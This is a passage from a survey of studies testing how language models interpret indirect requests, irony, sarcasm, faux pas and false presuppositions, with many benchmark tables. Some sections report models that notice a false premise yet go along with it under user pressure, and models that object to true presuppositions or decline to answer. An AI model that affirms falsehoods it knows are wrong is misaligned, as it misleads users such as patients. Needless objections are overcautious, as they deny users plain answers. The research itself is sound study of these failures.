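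The study's design is more useful than the claim about scale. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios with hints and other non-conventional indirect speech acts, and 30 pairs of scenarios with conventional ones. Each pair puts the same sentence into two contexts. In one pair, Fausto and Margherita are going out to eat, and Fausto asks "Can you drive?" If he is tired, this is a request, but if she has a headache, he is asking whether she is fit to drive. Raters scored every interpretation from 1 (not plausible) to 5 (very plausible), so they could give two readings high scores when a speaker might intend both. Twenty-one Italian speakers rated 81 of the 100 scenarios, with seven raters per scenario.

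| Scenario | Reading | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, meant indirectly | Pragmatic | 4.64 | 4.90 | 4.23 | 4.90 |
| | Literal | 2.57 | 2.87 | 2.27 | 3.80 |
| Non-conventional | Pragmatic | 4.22 | 4.76 | 3.44 | 3.39 |
| | Literal | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.89 | 4.39 |
| Conventional, meant literally | Pragmatic | 3.60 | 4.03 | 3.50 | 4.27 |
| | Literal | 3.58 | 4.03 | 3.10 | 4.53 |

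All three models strongly favoured the pragmatic reading of conventional forms. GPT-4o also strongly favoured it for non-conventional forms, while Llama rated the literal reading a full point higher. This fits the idea that small models can interpret set phrases but struggle without them, and READI's open models show the same pattern on mild hints. But Gemini rated the pragmatic reading of non-conventional forms only slightly higher than Llama did.

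Worked examples don't seem to close the gap. Brunato (2026), in *Steering Pragmatic Interpretation in LLMs*, gave three models examples of correctly interpreted indirect speech acts in Italian. The models improved substantially on conventional forms, but their gains on non-conventional ones were small and unstable. Combining examples with guided reasoning looked more promising, much as it did for indirect replies in English.

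### The same sentence as a remark and a request

For *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 pairs of test items, each using the same statement for two purposes. When Younghee is getting ready to go out and asks Cheolsu about the weather, his reply "It's nice outside" gives information. When she says it to him after he has spent the whole day on the sofa, it is a suggestion to go out. The model chooses from four speech acts, including the direct and indirect ones.

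The researchers tested 52 people and 12 models from early 2024 or earlier. The indirect items were directives, which try to get the hearer to do something; commitments, such as promises; and expressions of feeling, such as praise. The table shows accuracy on each type for people and four of the models.

| | Directives | Commitments | Expressions of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.5% | 76.9% | 90.8% |
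| Claude 3 Opus | 63.3% | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Mistral Large | 37.5% | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| Solar (10.7 billion) | 32.5% | 38.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 23.3% | 53.3% | 65.0% |

Directives were the hardest type for people and for every model except Llama 3. Several models scored below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests that the direct option was attracting them. (The paper's breakdown for GPT-4 is identical to Mistral Small's and doesn't match GPT-4's own average, so it is probably a copying error.)

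The difference between types is partly a difference between familiar phrases and hints. Most of the expressions of feeling are idioms, such as calling food "honey-flavoured" to say that it is delicious, and a model can learn those as set phrases. Nearly 63% of the directives state a fact and leave the listener to work out what to do. In one, a member of staff tells people queuing outside a restaurant "It's sold out". The answer key classes this as a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models called it information, so the key is probably wrong. By contrast, 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised "It's too cold" as a request when the speaker was pointing at an air conditioner.

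Koo and colleagues also compared the scores of 11 of the models with the same models' results on an earlier Korean test of implicature. They report a Kendall correlation of 0.73 between understanding indirect speech acts and understanding implicature, which means that about six out of seven pairs of models come in the same order on both tests. The correlation for direct speech acts was only 0.31, so general ability alone doesn't explain the link.

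The figure needs a correction, though. In the source table, the column labelled as one kind of implicature is actually the average of the four columns before it, so the headings have slipped by one place. If the correlations follow the same columns, 0.73 is the correlation for one kind of implicature, and the correlation for implicature overall is 0.59. Both numbers are imprecise because there are only 11 models. It is still reasonable to conclude that the two abilities are related, as one would expect if a hint is an implicature that conveys a request.

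### Hearing a request that nobody made

The opposite error is to treat a sincere question or a plain remark as a request. Steps 3 and 4 of Searle's derivation help avoid this. A doctor who asks a patient with an injured shoulder "Can you drive?" wants to know the answer and doesn't already know it, so the derivation stops there and the question isn't interpreted as a request. The error could cause harm when software acts on what users say. Someone who asks an assistant "Can you delete these files?" may only want to know whether it has permission.

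READI and VAGUE can't detect over-reading, because a request is the right answer to every item. A test for over-reading needs sentences that are requests in some contexts but not in others, as in the Korean pairs. The table shows how often people and some of the stronger models chose the right speech act in each kind of context.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% |
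| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Large | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 87.5% | 45.8% |

Claude 3 Opus appears almost 17 points better than GPT-4 on the indirect items alone, but the two are level across direct and indirect items together, at about 72% and 71%. GPT-4 tended to take statements at face value and Opus did not, so GPT-4 lost points on the indirect items and Opus lost points on the direct ones. Not all of Opus's errors on direct items came from seeing hints that weren't there, since some of the wrong options fitted neither the literal nor the indirect reading. Even so, only a test with both kinds of item can show whether a model understands hints better or is just more inclined to treat statements as hints.

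The Italian pairs were meant to serve the same purpose but were less decisive. In contexts designed to make a sentence literal, people rated the pragmatic reading (3.60) about as plausible as the literal one (3.58). For example, if Fausto asks whether Margherita's headache will let her drive, he presumably also hopes that she will. GPT-4o rated both readings 4.03, which looks like over-reading according to the answer key but like good judgement given the human ratings.

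Ratings also differed widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. People took "Why don't we make pizza tonight?" as a suggestion even in the literal context, rating that reading 4.57 and the literal one 1.29. "Si può sapere cosa stai facendo?", roughly "May one ask what you're doing?", is a reproach when said to someone about to put sugar in the pasta water, but a question when said to someone whose cooking smells good. In the second context, people rated the reproach 1.00 and the question 4.86, and all three models rated them 1 and 5. Only items like this one, where people agree that the speaker meant no more than the words, can be used to show that a model reads too much into a sentence.

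Written tests also give models no access to tone of voice. In *The Role of Prosody in Disambiguating English Indirect Requests*, Trott, Reed and colleagues (2022) consider tone as one way listeners might tell whether "My office is really hot" is a complaint or a request to turn on the air conditioning.

### When the speaker knows that the heater is broken

Trott and Bergen devised a test in which the correct reading depends on what the speaker knows. In one of their eight stories, a character says "It's cold in here" where the heater is broken. The reader always knows about the heater, but the speaker was present when the fault was discovered in only one of the two versions. If she doesn't know the heater is broken, she may well be asking someone to turn it on, but if she does, she is probably just complaining, because the request would be pointless. The reader chooses between a paraphrase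 that states the request and one that doesn't.

The useful measure is how much the reader's choice changes with the speaker's knowledge:

sensitivity = share of request readings when she doesn't know − share when she does

A reader scores zero if they always hear a request, never hear one, or rely on their own knowledge of the heater, which is the same in both versions. Recognizing "It's cold in here" as the textbook example of a hint doesn't help either. In Trott and Bergen's experiments, people did change their interpretation depending on what the speaker knew, and how well they reasoned about other minds predicted how much they changed it.

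Cameron Jones, Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen later gave the task to both language models and people. It is one of six experiments in EPITOME (2024), which tests *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Models matched people on several of the six but made systematic errors on others, especially where they had to work out what a speaker meant from what the speaker knew, as the heater story requires. Lombardi and Lenci (2024), in *Large Language Models and Theory of Mind*, also combined indirect speech acts with stories about false beliefs, out of concern that models might pass ordinary tests by knowing the idioms. Both studies used models from before 2025. READI includes newer models, but none of its items tests whether they recognise that a familiar hint is, this time, only a complaint.

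## Do models understand irony, metaphor and humour?

"Oh, it is so pleasant here" can be a compliment or a complaint, and the words alone don't show which. In short written stories, the strongest models now choose the intended reading of such remarks almost every time. Models from 2022 often took them literally, and many open models still do. Models prompted to look for sarcasm tend to find it in sincere remarks.

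### Seven phenomena, with labelled wrong answers

The remark comes from a set of questions that Sammy Floyd and other researchers wrote for experiments with people. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, gave the questions to seven language models. The questions cover seven phenomena:

- Deceit: a boy who has just switched off the television tells his mother that he has been reading. Why?
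- Indirect speech: a woman points at a full bag of rubbish and asks her husband whether he is going out.
- Irony: a speaker says the opposite of what he thinks.
- Maxims: a woman whose friend asks about the man she was with last night replies by praising the latte.
- Metaphor: "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts."
- Humour: which of five endings makes a joke funny?
- Coherence: do two sentences form a sensible story?

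In the irony example, Stefan and Kim fight constantly in the back of the car on a holiday, and their father remarks how pleasant it is. The model must choose what he wanted to convey:

- He doesn't want to hear his children argue. (correct)
- He likes hearing them fight. (literal)
- The air conditioning is cooling them down. (associative)
- He has remembered his wife's birthday. (unrelated)

The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the 374 people in the original experiments had received. They scored answers by the log-likelihood of each option number and presented each question with its options in five different orders.

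The three models with under a billion parameters did no better than guessing. The three strongest were Flan-T5-XL, the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct and OpenAI's text-davinci-002. They beat chance on every task, except for Tk-Instruct on maxims, and sometimes came close to human performance. Humour, irony and maxims were the hardest for the models overall. On humour, text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time. Hu and colleagues note that in all three tasks a speaker violates the listener's expectations, and suggest that the models may not represent those expectations well.

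People who missed the correct answer usually chose the literal one, and so did the stronger models, so they had understood the literal meaning but not the intended one. On a metaphor question, text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5-XL preferred the wrong answer that the investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do over the wrong answer that the company had hired squirrels. On humour, text-davinci-002 preferred a slapstick ending to the other wrong ones, so it could partly recognise the form of a joke.

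For each task, the researchers also correlated the share of people who answered each question correctly with the probability a model gave to the correct answer. The correlations were generally higher for larger models, and were strongest on indirect speech, irony, maxims and metaphor. This could mean that models and people reason alike, but some stories also contain strong clues, such as a statement that a character becomes angry, which would make a question easier for both.

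### Taking away the story

To see how much the answers depended on context, Hu and colleagues removed the stories and left only the remark, the question and the options. They gave this version to 30 new participants and the three strongest models. They left out humour and coherence because those tasks have no separate story to remove.

People and models showed a similar pattern. Accuracy fell most on irony, followed by deceit and maxims, and less on indirect speech and metaphor. A metaphor is usually recognisable without the story because investors can't literally be squirrels, but a car can literally be pleasant. If the story doesn't mention the children fighting, the literal answer is the sensible one, so a model should score lower on irony. A model that still chose the ironic answer would be assuming irony by default.

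The models may have needed little information from the story, though. When the researchers shuffled its words, including those of the remark, the models still did reasonably well on most tasks. The word "fighting" alone may be enough to rule out a pleasant journey. Metaphor was the exception, perhaps because shuffling also breaks up the comparison the model has to interpret. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories.

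Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the models represented what speakers think or relied on cues of this kind. *On Emergent Social World Models* later found that, across 48 open models, accuracy on pragmatic tests correlated with accuracy on theory-of-mind tests (r = 0.68), and that theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than general language scores did. A shared mechanism could explain these results, but correlations between test scores don't establish that there is one.

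### Which gaps have closed

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight newer models the same English questions, except for five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese. They turned off the models' built-in thinking or minimised it. The table shows five of these models alongside GPT-4o's answer-only scores from Sato and colleagues, who did not test humour or coherence.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen3 (32B) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
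|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 97% | 78% | 90% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Indirect speech | 93% | 88% | 95% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Irony | 69% | 51% | 65% | 77% | 80% | 97% |
| Maxims | 76% | 63% | 75% | 73% | 85% | 98% |
| Metaphor | 88% | 45% | 78% | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Humour | – | 23% | 63% | 73% | 93% | 100% |
| Coherence | – | 53% | 81% | 79% | 81% | 92% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash has closed all three gaps from 2022. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has largely closed the humour gap but still gets one in five irony questions wrong. Llama 3.3 gets about a third of the irony questions wrong despite its 70 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama picks the right punchline about as often as it would by guessing.

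GPT-4o scored higher on metaphor than on irony, and prompts that described a theory of pragmatics helped with both. The Gricean prompt raised its score from 88% to 96% on metaphor and from 69% to 92% on irony, which is about the human level.

Models still typically err by taking words literally, as they did in 2022. Cao and colleagues found that more than 84% of wrong answers on irony were literal readings. Asking models to reason about the speaker's state of mind made literal errors less common, but many of the remaining errors on these short stories were other misreadings.

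The near-perfect scores should be treated with some caution, because the questions have been online for years and newer models may have been trained on them. A few of the questions also have doubtful answers. GPT-4o failed one of these with every prompt. In it, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The answer key treats this as irony, but a teacher could sincerely think that the exam had underrated a clever child. Sato and colleagues suggest that such questions may have no definite answer.

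### The same words, meant sincerely

The irony task contains only ironic remarks, so it has the same weakness as the tests made up entirely of requests. A fair test needs a matched sincere version of each story. If Stefan and Kim had slept through the journey, their father's remark would be a plain statement, and the literal option would be correct. The sensitivity measure from the stories about the broken heater also works here. It is the share of ironic remarks that a model reads as ironic, minus the share of sincere remarks that it reads as ironic. A model that reads every remark as ironic scores zero on this measure, and its accuracy is 50% if the test has equal numbers of ironic and sincere remarks.

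Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, adapted 12 stories so that each could end with an ironic or a sincere remark, then asked whether the speaker believed what he had said. GPT-4 did better than a group of 50 people, while GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 did worse. GPT-3.5 showed a literal bias, getting every sincere remark right and making all its errors on ironic ones. LLaMA2 made errors on both kinds, so it was poor at telling them apart. The sincere versions were needed to distinguish these two failures, because both models made errors on the ironic ones.

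Context also matters when a model has to express irony. *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026) describes a very small test in which Claude chose how a character should look and sound while speaking a line. Claude gave a sarcastic line a manner that contradicted the words in all three runs with the earlier dialogue, and in none of the three without it.

### Failing to infer, or declining to answer

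Strachan and colleagues also tested hints and faux pas. In the hints test, the model had to explain what a remark meant and what action the speaker wanted. GPT-4 again did better than people, GPT-3.5 did about as well as people, and LLaMA2 did worse.

The faux pas results were almost the reverse. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong, while LLaMA2 got a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions.

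Both GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt. Their wrong answers nearly always said that the story didn't give enough information to know what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The models can't infer that Lisa didn't know.
2. They can think of that explanation, but don't rank it above the alternatives.
3. They consider it the most likely explanation, but won't commit to it without proof.

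To test these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

But "didn't know" was the right answer to every question, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have scored 100%. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. He was an awkward boy who wrote poetry, but he has changed a great deal since then. Amanda either complains to him about an awkward poet in her old class, which suggests she hasn't recognised him; asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way; or asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests she has recognised him.

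GPT-4's answers varied with these differences, as people's did. LLaMA2 didn't distinguish the second ending from the third, and it reported an offensive remark in every version of every story. Its excellent score on the original test had come at least partly from a bias towards finding a faux pas. GPT-4 was still more cautious than people, declining to choose in 42 of its 90 answers about the neutral endings, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

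Any pragmatic test can confuse a model that misses an implied meaning with one that finds it but won't commit, because implied meanings are never certain. A speaker can always cancel an implicature, so "It's unclear" is defensible even when one reading is far more likely than the others. Marking that answer wrong gives both models the same score. Asking for the most likely reading separates them, as long as the same answer isn't right for every question. Both failures leave a user who asks an ordinary question without an answer, but a cautious model may only need a different question, whereas a model that can't make the inference needs more than that.

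### Sarcasm, and finding too much of it

Naming the type of sarcasm is much harder for models than choosing among four readings of a remark. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) took 690 short dialogue clips from an existing sarcasm collection and labelled each sarcastic line with one of seven types. They asked five models to choose among those types and "not sarcasm". The best result was 57.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning.

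This result is weaker than it looks. Based on the published percentages, about 351 of the clips are not sarcastic, so a program that always answered "not sarcasm" would score 51%. Without examples or reasoning, four of the five models scored lower than that, and Claude scored only slightly higher. But these scores also understate how often models notice sarcasm, because a model gets no credit if it recognises a line as sarcastic but calls it polite instead of deadpan.

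Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to name the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the remark, and look for a mismatch. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each label and how often a fifth human annotator agreed with the label the original four had settled on.

| Label | Step-by-step reasoning | Emotion prompt | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sarcasm | 91% | 66% | 95% |
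| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Obnoxious | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Brooding | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Raging | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Manic | 20% | 20% | 75% |

The emotion prompt improved results on six of the seven types of sarcasm but lowered overall accuracy to 52.3%, because the model now labelled a third of the non-sarcastic lines as sarcastic. The prompt would have looked successful on a test with only sarcastic lines.

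Other systems also mistake sincere text for sarcasm. This was the most common error of the sarcasm detector in *SEVADE* (2025), which, for example, took a rhetorical question in a debate for mockery. Hearing the speaker doesn't necessarily prevent the error. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) found that giving models a transcript as well as the audio made them wrongly detect irony in an extra 1% to 12% of samples. The models took an expressive voice with plain words to be contradictory, and therefore ironic.

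False alarms matter more in ordinary conversation than in these tests, where about half the lines may be sarcastic. Suppose that one remark in twenty is sarcastic (an invented figure), and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made errors at the same rates as on the clips. Of 1,000 remarks, 50 would be sarcastic and 950 sincere. The model would mistake about 84 of the sincere remarks for sarcasm with step-by-step reasoning, and about 319 with the emotion prompt.

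## Do models notice what a question takes for granted?

Language models often answer a question that rests on a false assumption as if the assumption were true, even when they would get the fact right if asked directly. For example, the question "When did Sweden abolish its monarchy?" presupposes that Sweden did so, but Sweden still has a king. A model can fail to recognise the presupposition, misjudge whether it is true, or recognise that it is false but not correct it in the answer.

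| What goes wrong | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| It doesn't recognise the presupposition | "In 1974." Asked what the question assumes, it replies "Nothing, it only asks for a date." |
| It misjudges the presupposition | "You're assuming that Sweden abolished its monarchy, which is right. It did so in 1974." |
| It doesn't correct the presupposition | Its thinking notes that Sweden has a king, but its answer is "The decisive year was 1974." |
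| Nothing | "Sweden still has a monarchy. You may have in mind the constitution of 1974, which took away the king's remaining political powers." |

A user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model failed to detect a false assumption or detected it without correcting it, so researchers test detection and correction separately.

### Recognising a presupposition

A trigger is a word or construction that signals a presupposition, such as "stopped" in "Ann stopped smoking". *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, a test built around eight kinds of trigger, including possessives, "only" and "both". In one of its inference pairs, a model given "Jo's cat yawned" should answer that "Jo has a cat" follows. It should also answer that "Jo doesn't have a cat" is false and that "Amy has a cat" could be true or false.

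A presupposition *projects* when it still holds after the sentence is negated, turned into a question or changed in a similar way. To test this, IMPPRES repeats the three pairs with "Jo's cat didn't yawn", "It's possible that Jo's cat yawned", "Did Jo's cat yawn?" and "If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK". Four control pairs test whether the model correctly handles the effect of these changes on an ordinary entailment. For example, "Did Jo's cat yawn?" doesn't imply that the cat yawned. A program filled in templates to make 100 sets of these 19 pairs for each kind of trigger.

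The main model was BERT, released by Google in 2018, which the researchers tuned on a general collection of inference pairs. BERT always recognised that "Jo's cat" implies a cat, but almost never that "Both flowers that bloomed died" implies exactly two flowers. When BERT passed the control and recognised a presupposition in the plain sentence, it also recognised that presupposition in the other settings at least 80% of the time. But a much cruder model, which ignored word order, scored at least 90% on the same kind of check, so a model can get these items right just by spotting the trigger anywhere in the sentence.

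Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, tested whether models used shortcuts by altering the test items. When they changed the name in the first sentence, so that the sentence no longer had any bearing on whether the person in the second sentence owned something, BERT's accuracy on possessives fell from 70.6% to 26.3%. When they cut the second half of the first sentence, accuracy rose in 13 of 18 comparisons, although the cut often removed the words that the presupposition depended on. They concluded that BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, relied on surface cues.

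In one of their experiments, BERT did better than that conclusion suggests. They turned sentences like "Alice's painting is amazing" into "Alice is amazing", which doesn't imply that she has a painting. BERT dropped 703 of its 707 "follows" answers, so it did respond to the missing possessive. Most of its errors were pairs it still labelled as contradictions, perhaps because the second sentence contained a negation.

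Template sentences also don't show the exceptions to projection. In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) took 1,279 passages covering ten kinds of trigger from a corpus of American English, and wrote a version of each with the negation added or removed. Five people rated how likely each presupposition was to be true. For example, they inferred from "Brother S burst into tears" that he hadn't been crying before, but were less sure of this after reading the negated version.

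RoBERTa and a larger model, DeBERTa, agreed with people on about 89% of the negated sentences where the presupposition survived, but on only about 32% of those where negation cancelled it. The second figure is about what guessing among three labels would give. The models had apparently learned that presuppositions survive negation, but not the exceptions. However, they also scored only 39% on all the sentences that people labelled undetermined, so part of the problem may be that they rarely chose that label.

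These models are small and old, but newer ones can struggle with recognition too. In experiments by Kou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B struggled with it in non-thinking mode.

### Questions with false assumptions

Unlike an ordinary question, an inference pair identifies the assumption the model should examine. Two collections published in 2023 used real questions to test whether models would notice such assumptions on their own. (QA)² took its questions from search engines, and CREPE from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE contain a false presupposition.

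Later studies used questions on subjects where an uncorrected error could do harm. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tested models on German politics. Each of its 1,104 prompts falsely places a politician at another party's conference. One asks whether the far-right AfD resented the fact that its co-leader Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers varied the presupposition trigger, the linguistic setting (a question, a negation or "possibly"), the parties and the plausibility of the event. They collected three answers to each prompt from each model, and annotators classified the answers by hand.

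| Model | Rejected the presupposition | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

(The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50.05%, but only the lower figure fits its tables.)

GPT-4o did about equally well in all three settings, so projection wasn't its main difficulty. Plausibility made a much larger difference. It rejected 94% of the unlikely events, such as karaoke, but only 74% of the likely ones, such as speeches. It also rejected 70% of claims about two neighbouring left-wing parties, compared with 91% of those about the parties furthest apart. GPT-4o seems to have rejected events partly because they sounded odd, which would make it more likely to accept believable errors. The researchers chose events they expected people to reject but didn't test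 people, and some readers might also accept that a politician had given a speech to a rival party.

Correction rates were even lower for medical questions. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model build 994 common myths about cancer into patients' questions. One question is about a man who believes that colorectal cancer means wearing a colostomy bag, although surgeons can often avoid a permanent one by reconnecting the bowel. The model that wrote each question also answered it, and GPT-4o checked the answer. The researchers kept the questions whose false presuppositions the answers had not corrected, and cancer doctors approved 585 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected 27.2% of the presuppositions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo 15.4% and GPT-4o 5.8%. A system in which several models play doctors and discuss the case fully corrected 2.2%.

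The selection makes these rates lower than they would be on ordinary patients' questions. It also makes the ranking unfair, because the team ran the procedure separately against GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, and just over half of the initial pool were questions that GPT-4o had failed. The version of *Cancer-Myth* published in 2026 adds models that were not used to select the questions. None of the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, corrected more than 43%. That is an improvement, though stronger models have appeared since, and the questions are still harder than average.

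### When a model should go along

People often accommodate new presuppositions, accepting them without comment, and they are usually right to do so. If a colleague says "I have to take my dog to the vet", listeners accept that the colleague has a dog, although they might question "I have to take my penguin to the vet". Models constantly have to accommodate too. A user who asks how to get a nervous dog into a car doesn't want to be told that the model can't confirm the dog exists.

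The model should be more willing to object when the presupposition concerns a public fact, the user has no special knowledge of it, and a wrong answer would do harm. Some cases fall in between, such as a question from Cancer-Myth in which a woman who had chemotherapy for breast cancer five years ago asks when her knee pain from the treatment will end. The model can't know what caused the pain, so it should raise the possibility of another cause rather than tell her she is wrong.

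Other items involve a false presupposition only loosely. In one, a family asks how often a man with melanoma should have skin examinations, and the reference answer says that melanoma can also develop in the eyes and inside the body. A model could answer the question correctly and still lose the point for not mentioning this. Cancer-Myth therefore measures whether models give helpful warnings as well as whether they correct false beliefs.

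### The cost of correcting more

A prompt can easily make a model question more presuppositions. In the 2026 version of Cancer-Myth, optimised warnings raised the correction rate to 80%, but models then reported false presuppositions in 41% of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed contained none.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off across four sets of questions and several model families. Methods that corrected more false presuppositions nearly always challenged more true ones. The researchers also labelled 100 questions that users had put to chatbots, and found a false presupposition in about 13. They used this share to weight two scores from 1 to 5, one for correcting false presuppositions and one for leaving true ones alone:

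expected score = 0.13 × score on false + 0.87 × score on true

On this measure, answering the question directly was the best method, and telling the model to identify false presuppositions first was the worst. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and it may be higher for medical questions. The formula also gives unnecessary objections and missed corrections equal weight, even though a patient who wrongly believes that her cancer can't be treated could be harmed far more by a missed correction than another patient would be by an unneeded caveat.

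To find the source of the trade-off, Wang and colleagues gave models explicitly stated presuppositions and asked whether each was true, so the models could judge them without first having to recognise them. The table shows results without retrieved documents, except where web search is noted. Syn-QA² consists of artificial questions built from a database of facts.

| Model | Questions | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
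|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cancer-Myth | 93% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | Cancer-Myth | 98% | 22% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Cancer-Myth | 97% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Syn-QA² | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with web search | Syn-QA² | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Syn-QA² | 96% | 23% |

Llama 3 rejected almost every presupposition, so its high scores on false ones are little evidence of knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash distinguished true presuppositions from false ones fairly well for database facts but not for cancer, where it rejected two thirds of the true ones. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to models rejecting whatever they can't prove. That is a poor policy in conversation, because much of what people presuppose is true but can't be looked up.

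Checking facts also misses some mistaken assumptions. *XYBench* (2026) tests misconceptions about how to solve a problem. For instance, a user who wants to know a file's type might ask how to extract the last three characters of its name. The question contains no false statement, but the method fails for a file that ends in ".jpeg".

### Why models accept false premises

A model may accept a false premise because it doesn't know the fact, because it doesn't notice the premise, or because training has made it tend to go along with the user. The best way to test for missing knowledge is to keep the fact the same and change how the falsehood appears.

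*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) did this with Minerva-7B, using 25 facts and five ways of phrasing the matching falsehood. The model gave 18 wrong answers when the prompt presupposed the falsehood and 3 in a version labelled "false premise". It got 16 facts wrong only when the falsehood was presupposed and one only in the other version, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0003). Minerva could evidently correct most of these falsehoods, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its errors. It also correctly answered all 20 control questions with true premises, so its success on the "false premise" version didn't come from objecting to every premise.

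The user's request can have a similar effect. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises and found that routine task requests made them less likely to correct the premise. For example, a model that knows Sweden has a king might still write a quiz question about the year the country abolished its monarchy. The researchers also adjusted a model's internal processing without retraining it. Adjusting it in a direction learned from the model raised the correction rate from 0% to 50%, compared with 10% for a random direction. The adjustment is unlikely to have taught the model the facts, so the model probably already knew them.

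Cancer-Myth gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Doctors rated GPT-4-Turbo's answers to a separate set of patients' questions higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's (4.13 against 3.91 out of 5). But Gemini corrected more false presuppositions, so correcting patients evidently takes more than medical knowledge.

These results don't show whether models miss a false premise or notice it and go along with it, since either could make a model write the quiz question. *SPINE* (2026) can distinguish the two in some cases. It asks a model 100 CREPE questions and then pressures it over several turns. Another model scores how firmly each reply holds its position, and counts a collapse only when the reply asserts the false premise outright. If a model first corrects the premise and later asserts it, it must have noticed the error and then given in.

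To find out why other models accept a false premise from the start, researchers could compare copies of one model saved before and after preference training, as Kou and colleagues did for "some". The training would be the likely cause if the later copy accepted more false premises but still answered direct questions about the same facts correctly and still identified the premises when asked what a question assumed.

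## Do the results hold in natural dialogue and in other languages?

Models usually score lower on remarks from television dialogue than on remarks written for a test, and some also do much worse when the questions are in another language. These drops don't prove that the models are worse at pragmatic inference in those settings, because a sitcom question may have more tempting wrong answers than a constructed one, and a translated question may depend on an idiom that the original didn't contain.

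### From short stories to sitcom scenes

Cao and colleagues built a test of 943 multiple-choice questions in English and 943 in Chinese, covering eight phenomena. Most of the questions come from earlier work. In each language, 718 are yes/no items about indirect replies, from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used, and 165 are constructed questions on the seven phenomena that Hu and colleagues tested. The other 60 in each language are new and cover longer stretches of sitcom dialogue, with 20 each on humour, irony and flouted maxims. The English scenes come from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese ones from *My Own Swordsman*, a comedy set in a Ming dynasty inn.

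Only humour, irony and maxims appear in both constructed and sitcom form, so a fair comparison must be limited to those three. The table shows accuracy in English, averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

| | Humour: constructed | Humour: sitcom | Irony: constructed | Irony: sitcom | Maxims: constructed | Maxims: sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 78.3% | 97.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
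| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3% | 61.7% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 73.3% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 63.3% | 26.7% | 65.3% | 48.3% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| Average of all eight models | 61.3% | 41.7% | 65.7% | 54.4% | 68.3% | 52.7% |
| People | – | 66.0% | – | 85.0% | – | 79.0% |

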